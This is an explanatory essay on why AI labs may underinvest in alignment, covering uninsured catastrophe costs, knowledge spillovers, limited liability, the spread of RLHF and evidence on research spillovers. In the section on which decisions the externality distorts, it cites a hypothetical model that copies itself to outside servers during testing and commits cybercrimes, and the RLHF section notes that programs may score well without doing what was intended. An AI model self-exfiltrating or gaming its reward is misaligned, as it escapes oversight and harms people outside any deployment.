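# Why AI labs may underinvest in alignment: uninsured catastrophe, unrewarded knowledge, and the number of developers

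## Two different reasons to spend too little on alignment

Alignment research is work on making AI systems reliably pursue what their developers intend. Training alone does not ensure this. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) explains that developers train a language model to predict the next word of a text, but they want an accurate and helpful assistant. Those two aims only partly overlap. The corrections that developers add after the initial training can also fail on unfamiliar inputs, such as messages in a language that was rare in the training data. Alignment researchers look for better training objectives, ways to trace how a model arrives at an output, and tests whose results carry over to real use. Alignment research is part of safety research, which also includes measuring dangerous capabilities and controlling models that nobody fully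 trusts.

Developers, or labs, are the companies that train AI models at or near the most capable level. In late 2026 there are few of them. When Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that benchmarks AI models, revised its capability index at the end of October, Anthropic and OpenAI held the top five places. The leading model scored 58, and Google came next with 50. The best open-weight model, meaning one whose parameters anyone can download and run, was the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro with 46. Three weeks later, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), the order at the top was Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. Meta and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, are also developers. Gan's *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) lists both among the six AI and chip companies that signed the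 White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary safety commitments, in September 2026, along with Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and the chipmaker Nvidia.

A lab deciding how much to spend on alignment weighs the cost of the research against what it expects to gain. There are two reasons to expect its budget to be too small. First, most of the harm from an AI catastrophe, such as a loss of human control over a powerful system, would fall on people outside the lab. Second, much of what the lab learned about preventing a catastrophe would help its rivals.

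### Private benefit and social benefit

An externality is an effect of an activity that falls on people other than whoever controls the activity. *A Tale of Two Market Failures* (Jaffe, Newell and Stavins, 2004) gives the example of a factory whose owner pays for labour and steel, and so uses no more of either than production requires, but pays nothing for the smoke and so has no financial reason to limit it. Pollution is a negative externality, and a market left to itself produces too much of it. The catastrophe externality in AI is also negative. It is the part of a catastrophe's cost that falls on people other than the lab whose choices made the catastrophe more likely.

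By contrast, a firm that develops new knowledge, such as a better process, bears the whole cost, while part of the gain goes to competitors who learn from it and to customers who pay less than the improvement is worth to them. Economists call a gain that passes to others a spillover, or positive externality, and a market left to itself produces too little of whatever generates it. The knowledge spillover from alignment research is the benefit other labs get from one lab's safety findings without paying for it.

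A related term, public good, describes the thing supplied rather than the effect of supplying it. A public good is non-rivalrous (one person's use leaves no less for others) and non-excludable (nobody can keep others from using it). Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues give a stable climate as an example in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*. Ocean fish stocks don't qualify because each catch leaves fewer fish, and a satellite network doesn't because its operator can lock users out. Markets supply public goods poorly because each beneficiary can wait for somebody else to pay, which economists call free-riding.

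Labs may underinvest in alignment research because they receive only part of its benefit. The social benefit of one more unit of research is its value to everyone, including the lab. The private benefit is its value to the lab alone, and the lab's private share is the ratio of private to social benefit. Suppose a unit of alignment research costs $10 million. The first unit is worth $100 million to the world, the second $50 million, the third $33 million, and so on down to $10 million for the tenth. For the world as a whole, ten units are worth funding. A lab whose private share is one fifth gets $20 million from the first unit and $10 million from the second, and stops there. It underinvests by eight units, even if no one at the lab is careless or misinformed.

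Economic models of AI often contain such a gap. *GATE* (2025), a model of how AI automation might affect the economy, includes an "R&D wedge", a parameter that scales down the perceived returns to research. Its rationale is that participants in a decentralized market capture only a fraction of the benefits. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, studies a company that supplies a language model to several competing firms. The supplier may invest less in safety than would be best for the industry or the market as a whole, because it is not fully compensated for the surplus its investment creates. This shortfall arises within the supply chain, without any catastrophe or leak of knowledge to rival suppliers, so little can be inferred about a gap's cause from its existence alone.

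The private benefit of alignment work is not always small. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, points out that a lab that stopped its models from inventing facts would win customers, so competition encourages a good deal of reliability work. Trout, who works for a company that insures AI, argues that rare catastrophes are different because precautions against them bring no dependable commercial advantage. He cites a survey of machine learning experts in which 70% of respondents thought that safety research deserved more priority, or much more. Fewer respondents answered "much more" when the question's examples of safety research included everyday problems such as biased decisions, which Trout takes as a sign that catastrophic risks are the neglected part. This is weak evidence at best, because the survey records opinions about priorities, not returns on research, and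 someone can think safety research is underfunded without having a view on which market failure is responsible.

### Each failure without the other

A hypothetical lab that keeps every safety finding secret is considering a $50 million project that would lower the probability of its own system causing a catastrophe by one in a thousand. The catastrophe would cost the world $1 trillion, so the project has an expected social benefit of $1 billion. But the lab would be bankrupt after losing $20 billion, so the project is worth only $20 million to the lab, and it declines. Lawyers and economists call such a lab judgment-proof, because it cannot pay the full damages a court could award and is not deterred by the part it cannot pay. Rivals play no part in this decision, since they would learn nothing from the project.

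Now suppose a lab would pay the full $1 trillion for a catastrophe its own system caused, but its findings reach four rivals immediately. The rivals are liable for their own systems in the same way, and a catastrophe at one of them would cost this lab nothing. A project that lowers the probability of catastrophe by one in a thousand at each of the five labs is worth $5 billion. The lab that funds it gets $1 billion of that in lower expected damages, and the rivals get the other $4 billion. If the project costs $2 billion, the lab declines it, even though the lab is fully liable for its own accidents. Each rival would also decline the project and hope that another lab funded it.

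The private share is 2% in the first case and 20% in the second, and the two cases need different remedies. A rule that made the first lab pay in full would get its project funded, but it would not help the second lab, which already pays in full. Secrecy would raise the second lab's private share to 100%, but only by keeping the finding from the other four labs, which would cut the social benefit from $5 billion to $1 billion. The project costs $2 billion, so it would no longer be worth doing.

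Real labs fall somewhere between these extremes. They would pay for only some of the damage they cause, and some of the benefit of what they learn goes to others, so both failures reduce what a lab spends on alignment.

### The precedent in pollution and clean technology

Environmental economists had already analyzed this combination. In 2004, Jaffe and colleagues described new technology for reducing pollution as "doubly underprovided by markets", because one market failure affects its buyers and another affects its inventors. A power company that pays nothing for its emissions has little reason to buy a scrubber, which removes pollutants from exhaust gas. The inventor of a better scrubber cannot collect its full value even from willing buyers, because other firms learn from the design and competition holds down the price. Patents help, but successful innovators still capture only a fraction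 of the benefit to society, sometimes a very small one.

The two failures also interact. A policy that makes polluters pay raises the demand for cheap ways to pollute less, and with it the return to inventing them. Weak pollution policy therefore discourages invention even where inventions are well protected. Suppose a new filter would prevent $100 million of harm, and its inventor can collect half of what users are willing to pay. If polluters bear the full cost of their emissions, the filter is worth up to $100 million to them and the inventor earns $50 million. If they bear a tenth of the cost, the inventor earns $5 million. A perfect patent would double that to $10 million, still a tenth of what the filter is worth to society.

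Jaffe and colleagues cite a 1992 review by the economist Zvi Griliches to support the finding that research and development returns substantially more to society than to the firms that pay for it. That evidence long predates the frontier labs and concerns research in general, so it supports the existence of a spillover from alignment research but does not show how large it is.

The argument applies to AI with little change. A lab that expects to pay little if it causes a catastrophe has little use for findings that would prevent one, whether they are its own or somebody else's. It would not bid much to license a competitor's alignment breakthrough, for example. The one substantive difference is that the inventor of a scrubber and the company that runs the power plant are usually separate firms, whereas an AI lab both produces alignment findings and applies them to its own systems. The lab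 therefore still benefits from using its findings, even if they spread freely to others.

### How policy writing blurs the two

Discussions of AI policy seldom draw this distinction. In the 2026 *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio and colleagues begin their passage on market failures with harm to third parties. Their example is an AI system that can be used to create intimate images of people without their consent, a harm to the victims that is not reflected in the cost of developing the product. They conclude that companies may have too little incentive to invest in research and other efforts to reduce harm. The rest of the passage covers competition, which can put a firm at a disadvantage if it delays a release for more testing, and uncertainty about how far liability law reaches. The passage does not mention knowledge spillovers, even though its conclusion is partly about research.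 When findings leak to rivals, a lab may fund too little research even if it has to pay for all the harm it causes, but a reader of the passage could easily infer otherwise. The 2025 edition also made the comparison with pollution. It based its case for underinvestment on economic theory and acknowledged that empirical evidence was scarce.

Bengio and colleagues leave out one of the two failures, while Blomquist and colleagues, a group led from Oxford, merge them. They use "AI safety" in one place to mean protection against the negative externalities of AI systems, and in another to mean the knowledge, measures and practices that make systems safe. They argue that markets supply too little safety because companies pay the whole cost of safety measures and cannot capture the whole benefit, which fits either meaning. But a low risk of catastrophe is non-excludable, since no country or company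 can shut another out of it, whereas a lab can keep a safety technique to itself, at least for a time, even though the technique is non-rivalrous.

Blomquist and colleagues show some awareness of this. They distinguish technical, knowledge and institutional layers of public goods, and they leave for future research whether safety measures might be excludable, through patents and trade secrets, while the harm from their failure is not. They also worry that the public-good label could discourage private spending, because companies would come under pressure to share advances they had paid for alone. This worry concerns only the knowledge spillover, and it would be just as serious if every lab were fully liable for its accidents.

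Trout examines judgment-proofness, the race for market share and the spillovers of safety research as separate distortions, and separating them changes the conclusions. He finds, to his surprise, that judgment-proofness is not where insurance has the most to correct.

The race on Trout's list is a third force, the contest, in which labs compete for the prize of arriving first. Gan also separates it from the risk that a lab's speed imposes on others. A lab that bore all the losses from any catastrophe and kept all of its findings would still have a reason to hurry, because a rival that arrived first would take the prize. In research generally, the contest can counteract the effect of the spillover. Jaffe and colleagues mention a "rent-stealing" effect, in which one firm's research lowers the profits its competitors can expect, so an industry may end up doing too much research rather than too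 little.

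## How much of a catastrophe's cost reaches the lab

If a lab's AI system caused a catastrophe, the lab might have to pay damages, its shares would lose value, and it could lose years of expected profits. The last two are mostly the same loss, because a share's price reflects the profits investors expect. In the worst case, the lab's owners and staff would die along with everyone else. The harm that falls on other people is the catastrophe externality.

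Damages are an own-cause loss, because a court would award them only against a lab whose own system caused the harm. A shared loss falls on a lab no matter whose system caused the harm. Trout warns that an "AI Three Mile Island", named after the 1979 accident at an American nuclear plant, could devastate the whole industry. When Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026, it warned investors that a serious safety incident involving any frontier AI could hurt its business, even if its own models were not the cause (Ortutay, 2026, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*). Extinction would also be a shared loss. A lab's own precautions cannot protect it from a catastrophe caused by a rival, so its incentive to take them changes with the number of labs.

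### Limited liability

Under limited liability, a company's shareholders can lose the value of their shares but do not have to pay its debts themselves. A lab that causes more damage than it can pay for is judgment-proof, and its shareholders do not bear the excess. Suppose a lab is worth $1 trillion. Its shareholders lose $1 trillion whether its system does $1 trillion of damage or $10 trillion. They therefore save no money from a containment measure that would reduce the damage from $10 trillion to $1 trillion, even though it would prevent $9 trillion of losses to the world.

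Trout reports strong evidence for this effect from studies of environmental liability. He also describes an opposite effect, which the economist T. Randolph Beard identified. When an accident bankrupts a company, its remaining money goes to the victims, so money it spent on precautions comes partly out of their compensation. If a ruinous accident has a 50% chance of happening, $1 million of precautions costs the owners only $500,000 on average. If the chance is one in a thousand, it costs them $999,000, so the discount is too small to matter for rare catastrophes.

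The owners might also lose less than the maximum. When many AI agents interact, a court could struggle to trace harm to one developer. Governments also find it hard to let an essential industry fail after a disaster, so owners who expect a rescue have less reason to fear ruin.

### Three sizes of catastrophe

Current valuations give a rough idea of how much a lab's owners could lose. Anthropic's shares closed at $97.17 on their first day of trading in November 2026. At that price, ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026) values the company at about $1.75 trillion, while Bhuiyan's *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation* (2026) puts it at $1.3 trillion. The two totals imply about 18 billion and 13.4 billion shares, so the reports probably differ over which shares to count. OpenAI has no public share price, but its latest target is a valuation of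 $1.25 trillion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026). SpaceX, which owns xAI, is worth about $1.95 trillion, although much of that value comes from rockets and satellites.

The table compares these values with a $20 billion catastrophe, a $5 trillion catastrophe and human extinction. The cost of extinction is put at $82,000 trillion, which is the world's 8.2 billion people multiplied by $10 million, the value that US agencies commonly place on preventing one death. This doesn't count future generations.

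| Company | Approximate value | Share of a $20 billion loss | Share of a $5 trillion loss | Share of the loss from extinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $1.3–1.75 trillion | 100% | 26–35% | 0.002% |
| OpenAI | $1.25 trillion | 100% | 25% | 0.002% |
| SpaceX | $1.95 trillion | 100% | 39% | 0.002% |

An American value of life is too high for the world as a whole, since people in poorer countries can afford to pay less for safety. Even at a tenth of that value, the lab would bear only about 0.02% of the loss from extinction.

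These percentages are upper limits. A lab's value lies mostly in its algorithms, reputation and staff, which a court cannot easily seize and sell. After a $5 trillion catastrophe, the share price would also collapse long before a judge ruled on damages. The owners would still lose their money, which is what matters for deterrence, but the victims would receive much less than a quarter of their losses.

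Insurers would not fill the gap. Trout is all but certain that existing policies exclude war-like acts, nuclear or radiological harm and the failure of critical infrastructure, and they limit the payment for any single claim. Anthropic told investors that losses could exceed what insurers have the money or the expertise to cover, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026).

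### Trout's $20 billion test

All three companies in the table could bear a $20 billion loss, but when Trout considered a wider group of AI companies in 2025, he found that some probably could not. He chose $20 billion because he judged it to be the most that commercial insurers could cover for one company. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon each had net assets of hundreds of billions of dollars and could pay easily. Start-ups such as Mistral, worth about $6 billion, and Scale AI, worth about $13 billion, would probably have gone bankrupt. Anthropic, then worth about $60 billion, might have too, although Trout thought it the most likely of the start-ups to raise the money from investors. He was unsure about OpenAI, which was worth $300 billion but had lost an estimated $5 billion in 2024 and depended on investors whom a sudden liability could have scared off. xAI looked safer because it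 had Musk's personal fortune behind it and controlled a large supercomputer, although Trout could not tell whether it owned or rented the chips inside.

Trout therefore ranked judgment-proofness below the other distortions on his list. As a thought experiment, he asked whether Musk or OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, would act very differently if his company had to keep $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash in case of an accident. His gut feeling was that neither would.

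The labs' growth since then strengthens his conclusion for a $20 billion liability. Anthropic's value has risen more than twentyfold, and it raised about $119.5 billion from its share sales in November 2026 alone. But Trout based the $20 billion figure on the limits of the insurance market, not on an estimate of the damage AI could do. If a catastrophe caused $5 trillion in losses, others would bear most of them whichever company in the table was responsible, and even $80 billion in cash would cover less than 2%. His ranking is therefore persuasive for accidents that insurers could cover, but much less so for the catastrophes that worry alignment researchers most.

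### Two ways for a lab to fail

Trout also objects that the standard account of judgment-proofness is based only on the assets a company has today. The economists Mary Evans and Scott Gilpatric built a model that adds future profits. In their model, as Trout reports it, owners lose all of a company's future profits if it becomes insolvent, so they have a strong motive to keep it solvent. How this affects safety depends on what is most likely to make the company insolvent.

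A company can fail because an accident leaves it with damages it cannot pay, or because its ordinary business earns too little. Spending on precautions makes the first kind of failure less likely and the second more likely. If damages are the main threat, the company may take even more care than a company with unlimited money that had to pay for all the harm it caused. If weak profits are the main threat, it takes less care than you would expect from its limited assets alone.

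Suppose a lab expects future profits worth $1 trillion and is considering whether to delay a model by a month for more testing. The delay would lower the probability of a ruinous accident by 0.1 percentage points, which is worth $1 billion to the owners. If it would also raise the probability that the lab falls behind and fails by 0.3 percentage points, it would cost them $3 billion, so they release the model at once. If the lab has loyal customers and the delay raises its probability of failing by only 0.01 points, waiting costs $100 million, so they wait. Doubling the expected profits would double every dollar figure and change neither decision, because the lab would have more to lose both from an accident and from falling behind.

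Trout thinks that for many AI start-ups the more pressing fear is falling behind. They spend much more than they earn, and investors may abandon a company whose growth stalls. Labs' finances now differ widely. EconoTimes reports that in the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic had revenue of $17 billion and OpenAI had $10 billion. OpenAI's operating loss was 24 times Anthropic's, though accounting differences make the losses hard to compare. Other things being equal, Evans and Gilpatric's model would predict more pressure to cut safety spending at OpenAI. The revenue figures alone cannot show whether that has happened.

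Studies of other industries offer some evidence, linking low profit margins to less safe airlines and more workplace injuries, although a shortage of cash could explain these findings without any fear of bankruptcy. The model is also limited when applied to AI because it assumes that precautions only cost money, whereas some safety work makes a product more attractive. It also assumes that profits cluster around one likely outcome, but a lab betting on a new AI system may face either a huge success or a failure. Evans and Gilpatric acknowledge that such cases complicate the relationship between a company's assets and how much care it takes.

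### The argument that developers would die too

Extinction would take more than money from a lab's owners, because they and their families would die along with everyone else. The risk of extinction may therefore hardly be an externality at all, unlike smoke from a factory whose owner can live far away. A chief executive who knew that her next model had a serious chance of killing everyone would have strong reason to stop, even without the threat of a fine or a lawsuit. If labs take such risks anyway, they must either not know how large the risks are or sincerely disagree with those who think them large. In that case, making labs pay for the harm they cause wouldn't solve the problem, because they need better evidence about what their systems will do.

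In *Adam Smith Meets AI Doomers*, an economist argues that competition could lead labs to cause human extinction even if everyone involved saw the danger. One reason is that a researcher who quit in protest would achieve little, because the lab would hire someone else. A reader replied that this does not excuse the chief executive, who decides how the lab spends its money. If she values her own survival and believes the danger is near, it is hard to see why she would keep paying for more capable models.

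Economic models of a purely selfish society offer a way to test the argument. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, imagines a typical person who cares only about her own life. She divides her income between consumption, c, and spending to reduce a one-time risk of extinction, x. Everybody else does the same. She is spending the right amount when

u′(c) = −δ′(x) × β × V

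The left side is the value to her of consuming a little more. On the right, −δ′(x) is how much the risk falls when everyone spends a little more, V is the value of the rest of her life, and β discounts that value because it lies in the future.

Jones starts from a 1% risk of extinction over ten years. He assumes that at most half of this risk is avoidable, and that spending a full year's GDP would remove half of the avoidable part. Valuing a life at $10 million, he calculates that society should spend 15.8% of GDP every year to reduce the risk. Because these inputs are uncertain, he also runs 10 million simulations with different values. The best amount to spend averages 8.1% of GDP, but it is zero in a third of the simulations, because the risk is very small or spending does little to reduce it. Jones thinks the United States should spend at least 1% of GDP, or more than $310 billion a year,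 which is far above current levels (Gilson 2026).

The percentages are probably much too high. In Jones's starting case, spending a full year's GDP, about $85,000 per person, would lower the risk of extinction by a quarter of a percentage point. At $10 million a life, that reduction is worth $25,000 per person, less than a third of the cost. Yet the optimal spending in the model is more than one and a half years' GDP over the decade. This appears to be because Jones measures the value of a life in single years of consumption but treats ten years of spending as one unit, which makes the benefits look about ten times too large. With consistent units, the optimal spending in the starting case would be zero. A larger risk or more effective research could still justify a great deal of spending. Jones lists the effectiveness of such spending as an open question.

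Jones's simpler observation still holds after this correction. If a life is valued at $10 million, a person should be willing to pay $100,000 to avoid a 1% chance of death, so even selfish people would pay a lot for safety measures that work. That does not mean a selfish lab would pay, because the person in Jones's model bears the same share of the cost of safety as of the risk, and a lab's owner does not.

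A $1 billion project that lowered the probability of extinction by one in a million would cost each person 12 cents if all 8.2 billion people split the bill. The benefit to each would be worth $10 if a life is valued at $10 million, or $1 if it is valued at $1 million. If a lab worth $1.75 trillion paid for the project instead, a founder who owned 2% of the lab would bear $20 million of the cost. Her shares would be worth $35 billion, so if she valued her own life at $1 billion, the project would be worth about $36,000 to her. She would have to value her life at about $20 trillion to approve it, even if she knew exactly how large the risk was and would die with everyone else.

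The argument succeeds for larger reductions in risk. If the same project lowered the probability of extinction by one in a thousand, it would be worth $36 million to the founder, and she would fund it out of self-interest. The project is worth its cost to her if it lowers the risk by at least about one in 1,800, and to the world if it lowers the risk by as little as one in 82 million. The fear of death can therefore stop a lab from taking a large risk that it could cheaply avoid, but it leaves a wide range of worthwhile safety work unfunded.

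People who would die in the same catastrophe can also disagree about whether the risk is worth taking. In his slides, Jones describes a choice about AI that would raise economic growth to 10% a year but might kill everyone. Someone who values each doubling of income equally would accept a 33% chance of extinction. Someone for whom extra income loses its value faster would accept 2% or less, unless AI also promised to cure major diseases. Jones wonders whether entrepreneurs are less averse to risk than other people. If they are, a founder who decides for everybody may impose a risk that most people would refuse, even if everyone agrees on how large it is.

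Rivals weaken the argument further. As Jones explained to Gilson, a lab that slows down cannot prevent a catastrophe at another lab, and may believe that it would build AI more safely than its competitors. The argument about ignorance is also most convincing when applied to this belief. Trout describes a common form of optimism in which people estimate the average risk correctly but believe that their own is lower. If every lab thinks it is safer than the others, most of them are wrong, and they would take too little care even if they bore the entire cost of a catastrophe.

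Ignorance of the danger is a less plausible explanation. Anthropic told investors in its filing that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). In a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers that Jones cites, the median estimate of existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on how the question was worded. But a lab can accept that extinction is possible and still doubt that its next model adds much to the risk, or that another month of testing would reduce it. Such doubts are separate from the externality and make its effects worse.

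### Which decisions the externality distorts

The catastrophe externality affects every decision in which a lab pays for safety and other people get most of the protection. Alignment research is one example, even when a lab can keep its findings secret. The speed of development is another, since the lab earns the revenue from an earlier launch while the public bears most of the added risk. So is the decision to release a model, especially as a download, because the lab cannot take back copies that others have made. A lab can also put the public at risk before any release. Trout gives the example of a model that copies itself to outside servers during testing and commits major cybercrimes. The victims would never have been customers, so they could not have protected themselves by choosing a safer product.

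The externality can also discourage a lab from using safety methods it already knows. A monitoring system may slow a model down, and a thorough test may delay its launch. Knowledge spillovers, the other market failure, cannot explain this reluctance, because a lab that applies a published method to its own model produces little new knowledge for rivals to copy. The race to be first can also make a lab hold back.

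Tests for dangerous capabilities are a known method of this kind. They check, for example, whether a model could help someone build a weapon, and are meant to give early warning of a catastrophe. Trout cites press reports from 2024 and 2025 that leading labs had rushed such tests or run them only after releasing the model. In one of these reports, OpenAI employees told *The Washington Post* that the company had failed the first test of its promise to make its AI safe. Trout also points to OpenAI's decision to disband its "superalignment" team, which worked on controlling future systems more capable than humans. But that decision is evidence about the company's research priorities, not about whether it used the methods it had.

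Anthropic described similar pressures in its 2026 filing. It said that its models might develop too quickly for it to adopt adequate safety measures, according to Ortutay, and that additional safety testing could weaken its competitive position, according to EconoTimes. Companies list many risks in such filings partly to protect themselves from shareholder lawsuits, so these statements do not show that Anthropic has skipped any test, but they do show that it expects known precautions to put it at some disadvantage in the market.

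The press reports are more direct evidence, but they cover only a few incidents and cannot show how often labs neglect methods they know. They also don't show the labs' motives. A lab that expected others to bear most of the cost of a catastrophe would have reason to rush its tests, but so would a fully liable lab that feared a rival was about to take its customers.

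## How much of the benefit of safety knowledge the lab keeps

A lab that paid for all the harm it caused would still lose part of the return on its alignment research if other labs could use the results. How much it loses depends on how easily the results spread to rivals and what rivals can do with them.

A training method is non-rivalrous, meaning that one lab's use of it doesn't make it less useful to others. It is also hard to keep secret. Researchers publish it or take it with them when they change jobs. Competitors can also work backwards from the product by questioning a chatbot as often as they like, seeing how it handles dangerous requests, and training their own models to respond the same way.

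Rivals can't use everything a lab learns. A paper may leave out code, training data and failed attempts, and a rival needs its own skilled researchers to use the rest. The spillover rate, θ, is the fraction of one lab's safety knowledge that each rival can use. It is 0 for a perfect secret and 1 for a finding that rivals can copy in full. Suppose five labs would benefit equally from full use of a finding, and θ is one half. If the finding is worth $100 million to the lab that paid for it, each of the four rivals gets a benefit of $50 million. The lab's private share is $100 million of the $300 million total, or one third.

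In this example, the lab still gets its $100 million benefit, so it will fund the research if the cost is lower than that. The spillover leads to underinvestment only if the research costs between $100 million and $300 million, which is too much for one lab but worthwhile for all five together. The lab's own benefit shrinks if rivals use the finding to take its customers.

### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

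Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the best-known alignment method to have spread through the industry. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a program tries different actions and learns to repeat those that earn a high score. Programmers usually write the scoring rule, and the program may find a way to score well without doing what they wanted.

In 2017, Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind published a way to train a program without a written scoring rule. A person watches two short clips of the program's behaviour and picks the better one. A second program learns to predict these choices, and its predictions serve as the score. With about an hour of human effort, the researchers taught a simulated robot to do a backflip, which is easy to recognise but hard to define in a formula. They presented the method partly as an answer to concerns that AI systems would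 pursue different goals from the people who built them.

OpenAI later applied the method to language models. In early 2022 it reported that people preferred the answers of a small model trained with human feedback to those of GPT-3, which had more than 100 times as many parameters. In November 2022 it released ChatGPT, which it had trained the same way, and every competitor could see what the method could do for a product.

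By then the knowledge had already spread. Anyone could read the 2017 paper, and two researchers who worked on it had changed labs or later did so. Dario Amodei left OpenAI and co-founded Anthropic in 2021, and Jan Leike moved from DeepMind to OpenAI and then, in 2024, to Anthropic. Meta used human feedback to train the chat version of its Llama 2 model in 2023. Labs also built on one another's versions of the method. Anthropic's "constitutional AI" replaced some of the human judgements with those of an AI model following written principles, and OpenAI's "deliberative alignment" trained models to reason about written safety rules before answering. Trout describes RLHF and its descendants as central to current frontier systems.

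Labs that paid nothing for the original research have therefore earned a lot from products that depend on it. It is hard to say how much of Anthropic's revenue, for example, depends on the 2017 paper, because the company paid for its own refinements and another lab might have discovered the method a year or two later.

The case is good evidence that an alignment finding can spread to nearly every developer, but it gives little support to the claim that such spillovers discourage alignment research, because OpenAI and DeepMind did fund the work. OpenAI was a nonprofit at the time, so the prospect of profit may have mattered little to its decision. OpenAI later earned billions from ChatGPT, so a lab can keep only a small share of a finding's value and still earn a lot from it.

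### Research with high upfront costs

Trout uses RLHF as an example of incremental work because labs have spent years making small improvements to it, though it was a new idea in 2017. He is more worried about exploratory research, which looks for new approaches. Many experts doubt that refining current methods will be enough for more capable systems. Some want to build AI that is safe by design, or whose safety can be proved mathematically, which would take scientific breakthroughs. Several of the fields involved are only a few years old, so Trout expects that much of the basic research is still to be done.

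He argues that this kind of research has two features that discourage private funding. The first is large spillovers. Economists find that intangible assets such as algorithms spill over more than other assets do, and primary research usually spills over a good deal. The second is that the costs are fixed and upfront. A lab has to pay for the research before it knows whether the idea works, and it pays the same amount whether it uses the result in one product or in a hundred.

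Suppose a lab could spend $10 million on improving its feedback method and earn an extra $30 million from better products. It would go ahead even if its rivals immediately copied the improvement and gained just as much, provided they did not take its customers. Now suppose the lab could spend $600 million on an exploratory programme with a 10% chance of producing a result worth $4 billion to each of five labs. The programme's expected value is $2 billion for the five labs together but only $400 million for the lab that pays, so the lab would not fund it.

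If the same lab had twice as much business to protect, success might be worth $8 billion to it. The programme's expected value to the lab would rise to $800 million, and the lab would pay for the research even though rivals could copy the result. The lab's size matters because the programme's cost is fixed. Nor would it help the smaller lab to fund only a third of the programme, because a third of a breakthrough may be worth nothing. Spillovers might therefore reduce a lab's incremental work somewhat but end its exploratory work entirely.

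Trout says we should "strongly suspect" an undersupply of exploratory safety research. That wording fits the evidence, since his argument is theoretical and he reports mixed results from the closest studies of other industries. If fixed costs matter, companies in industries with a few large firms should invest more in pollution control. A 1986 study by Stephen Farber and Robert Martin found this pattern, but later work contradicted it.

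The argument also depends on the result leaking. A lab that expected to keep a breakthrough secret for several years could earn back its costs, especially if the breakthrough made its products better. A safety method that customers never notice would not bring in revenue, even if the lab kept it secret.

### The size of spillovers in other industries

Economists who measure research spillovers in other industries have to separate two effects of research by a company's rivals. The company can learn from that research, but it can also lose sales to the rivals because of it, which is called the rent-stealing effect.

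Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen separated the two effects in *Identifying Technology Spillovers and Product Market Rivalry* (2013), using data on American companies. They treated companies as technologically close if they held patents in similar fields, and as market rivals if they sold in the same industries. A company gains from another's research when the two work on similar technology but sell to different customers, and mostly loses when they sell to the same customers but use different technology. To establish cause and effect, they used changes in federal and state tax credits, which alter companies' research spending for reasons unrelated to how promising the research is. They found that the learning effect was much larger, and that the return to society was at least twice the return to the company that did the research.

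The gap was wider in a later update with more companies and data up to 2015. Lucking, Bloom and Van Reenen (2019), in *Have R&D Spillovers Declined in the 21st Century?*, studied 1,985 listed companies and estimated a return of about 58% to society and 14% to the company. In other words, if a company adds a dollar to its accumulated research and development, total output rises by about 58 cents a year, while the company gains 14 cents.

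| Effect of an extra dollar of research | Gain per year | Counts toward the company's return | Counts toward society's return |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company becomes more productive | 3.5 cents | Yes | Yes |
| The company takes sales from competitors | 10.1 cents | Yes | No |
| Other companies become more productive | 54.2 cents | No | Yes |

The company's private share is 14 divided by 58, or about 24%. The equivalent figures from the 2013 study were 21% and 55%, for a private share of 38%. Lucking and colleagues found that returns in 2015 were close to those 30 years earlier. Their totals are rough because they calculated them as if all companies were the same size and equally connected to one another.

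Companies also seem to respond to spillovers by doing less research. Arora, Belenzon and Sheer (2021), in *Knowledge Spillovers and Corporate Investment in Scientific Research*, examined 800,000 corporate scientific publications from 1980 to 2015, along with the patents that cite them. If a company's own patents cite its papers, the company is using its science. If its competitors' patents cite them, the science has spilled over to rivals. In the economists' model, a company expands its research until

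saving on its own inventions = cost of the research + profit lost to rivals who use it

The last term means that when knowledge spills over to a rival, the company loses profits as well as the chance to charge for that knowledge. Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto is the standard example. Apple, Microsoft and 3Com turned many of its discoveries into products, while Xerox earned back its investment from inventions close to its main business, such as the laser printer.

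As the model predicts, companies published more when they used their own science and less when rivals used it. In an earlier draft, Arora, Belenzon and Sheer (2020) also found that a company's research was worth less to investors when rivals cited it. By one estimate, about 0.6 of a citation from the company's own patents offset each citation from a rival's. They did not claim to have proved causation, but they got similar results when they used tax credits to isolate it. The problem has probably grown. In 1990, patents were about as likely to cite a company's own research as a rival's, but by 2015 citations to rivals' research were twice as common, according to the American Economic Association's *The risk of research* (2021).

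You would expect large spillovers between frontier labs because they build similar systems, hire from the same pool of researchers and do a lot of work that others can apply directly. Bloom and colleagues found that smaller companies produced lower social returns because they tended to work in technological niches, and the leading AI labs are neither small nor in a niche.

Still, a lab's private share of the benefit from alignment research may not be 24%. Most of the private return in the table comes from taking sales from competitors. Research on preventing a rare catastrophe is unlikely to win many customers, and without that gain the private share in the table would be only 6%. But these studies measure output and market value, while the main benefit of alignment research is preventing harm. How much a lab itself benefits from that depends on how much of the harm it would have to bear,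 which varies by lab.

Competitors also do not always hurt a lab by using its alignment research. A rival that uses a finding to make a more reliable chatbot may take the lab's customers, as in the model. But if the rival uses it only to prevent a catastrophe, the lab loses nothing and may even be safer, so it has a reason to share the finding. The studies of corporate science therefore apply best to alignment work that improves products.

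### Safety that customers pay for

A lab can profit from its safety knowledge without selling it, by building it into a product and charging more. Trout's example is a model that no longer invents facts. In some economic models he reviews, companies with similar products compete so hard on safety that they spend too much on it. Knowledge spillovers weaken this effect, because a safety improvement wins few customers if competitors can copy it.

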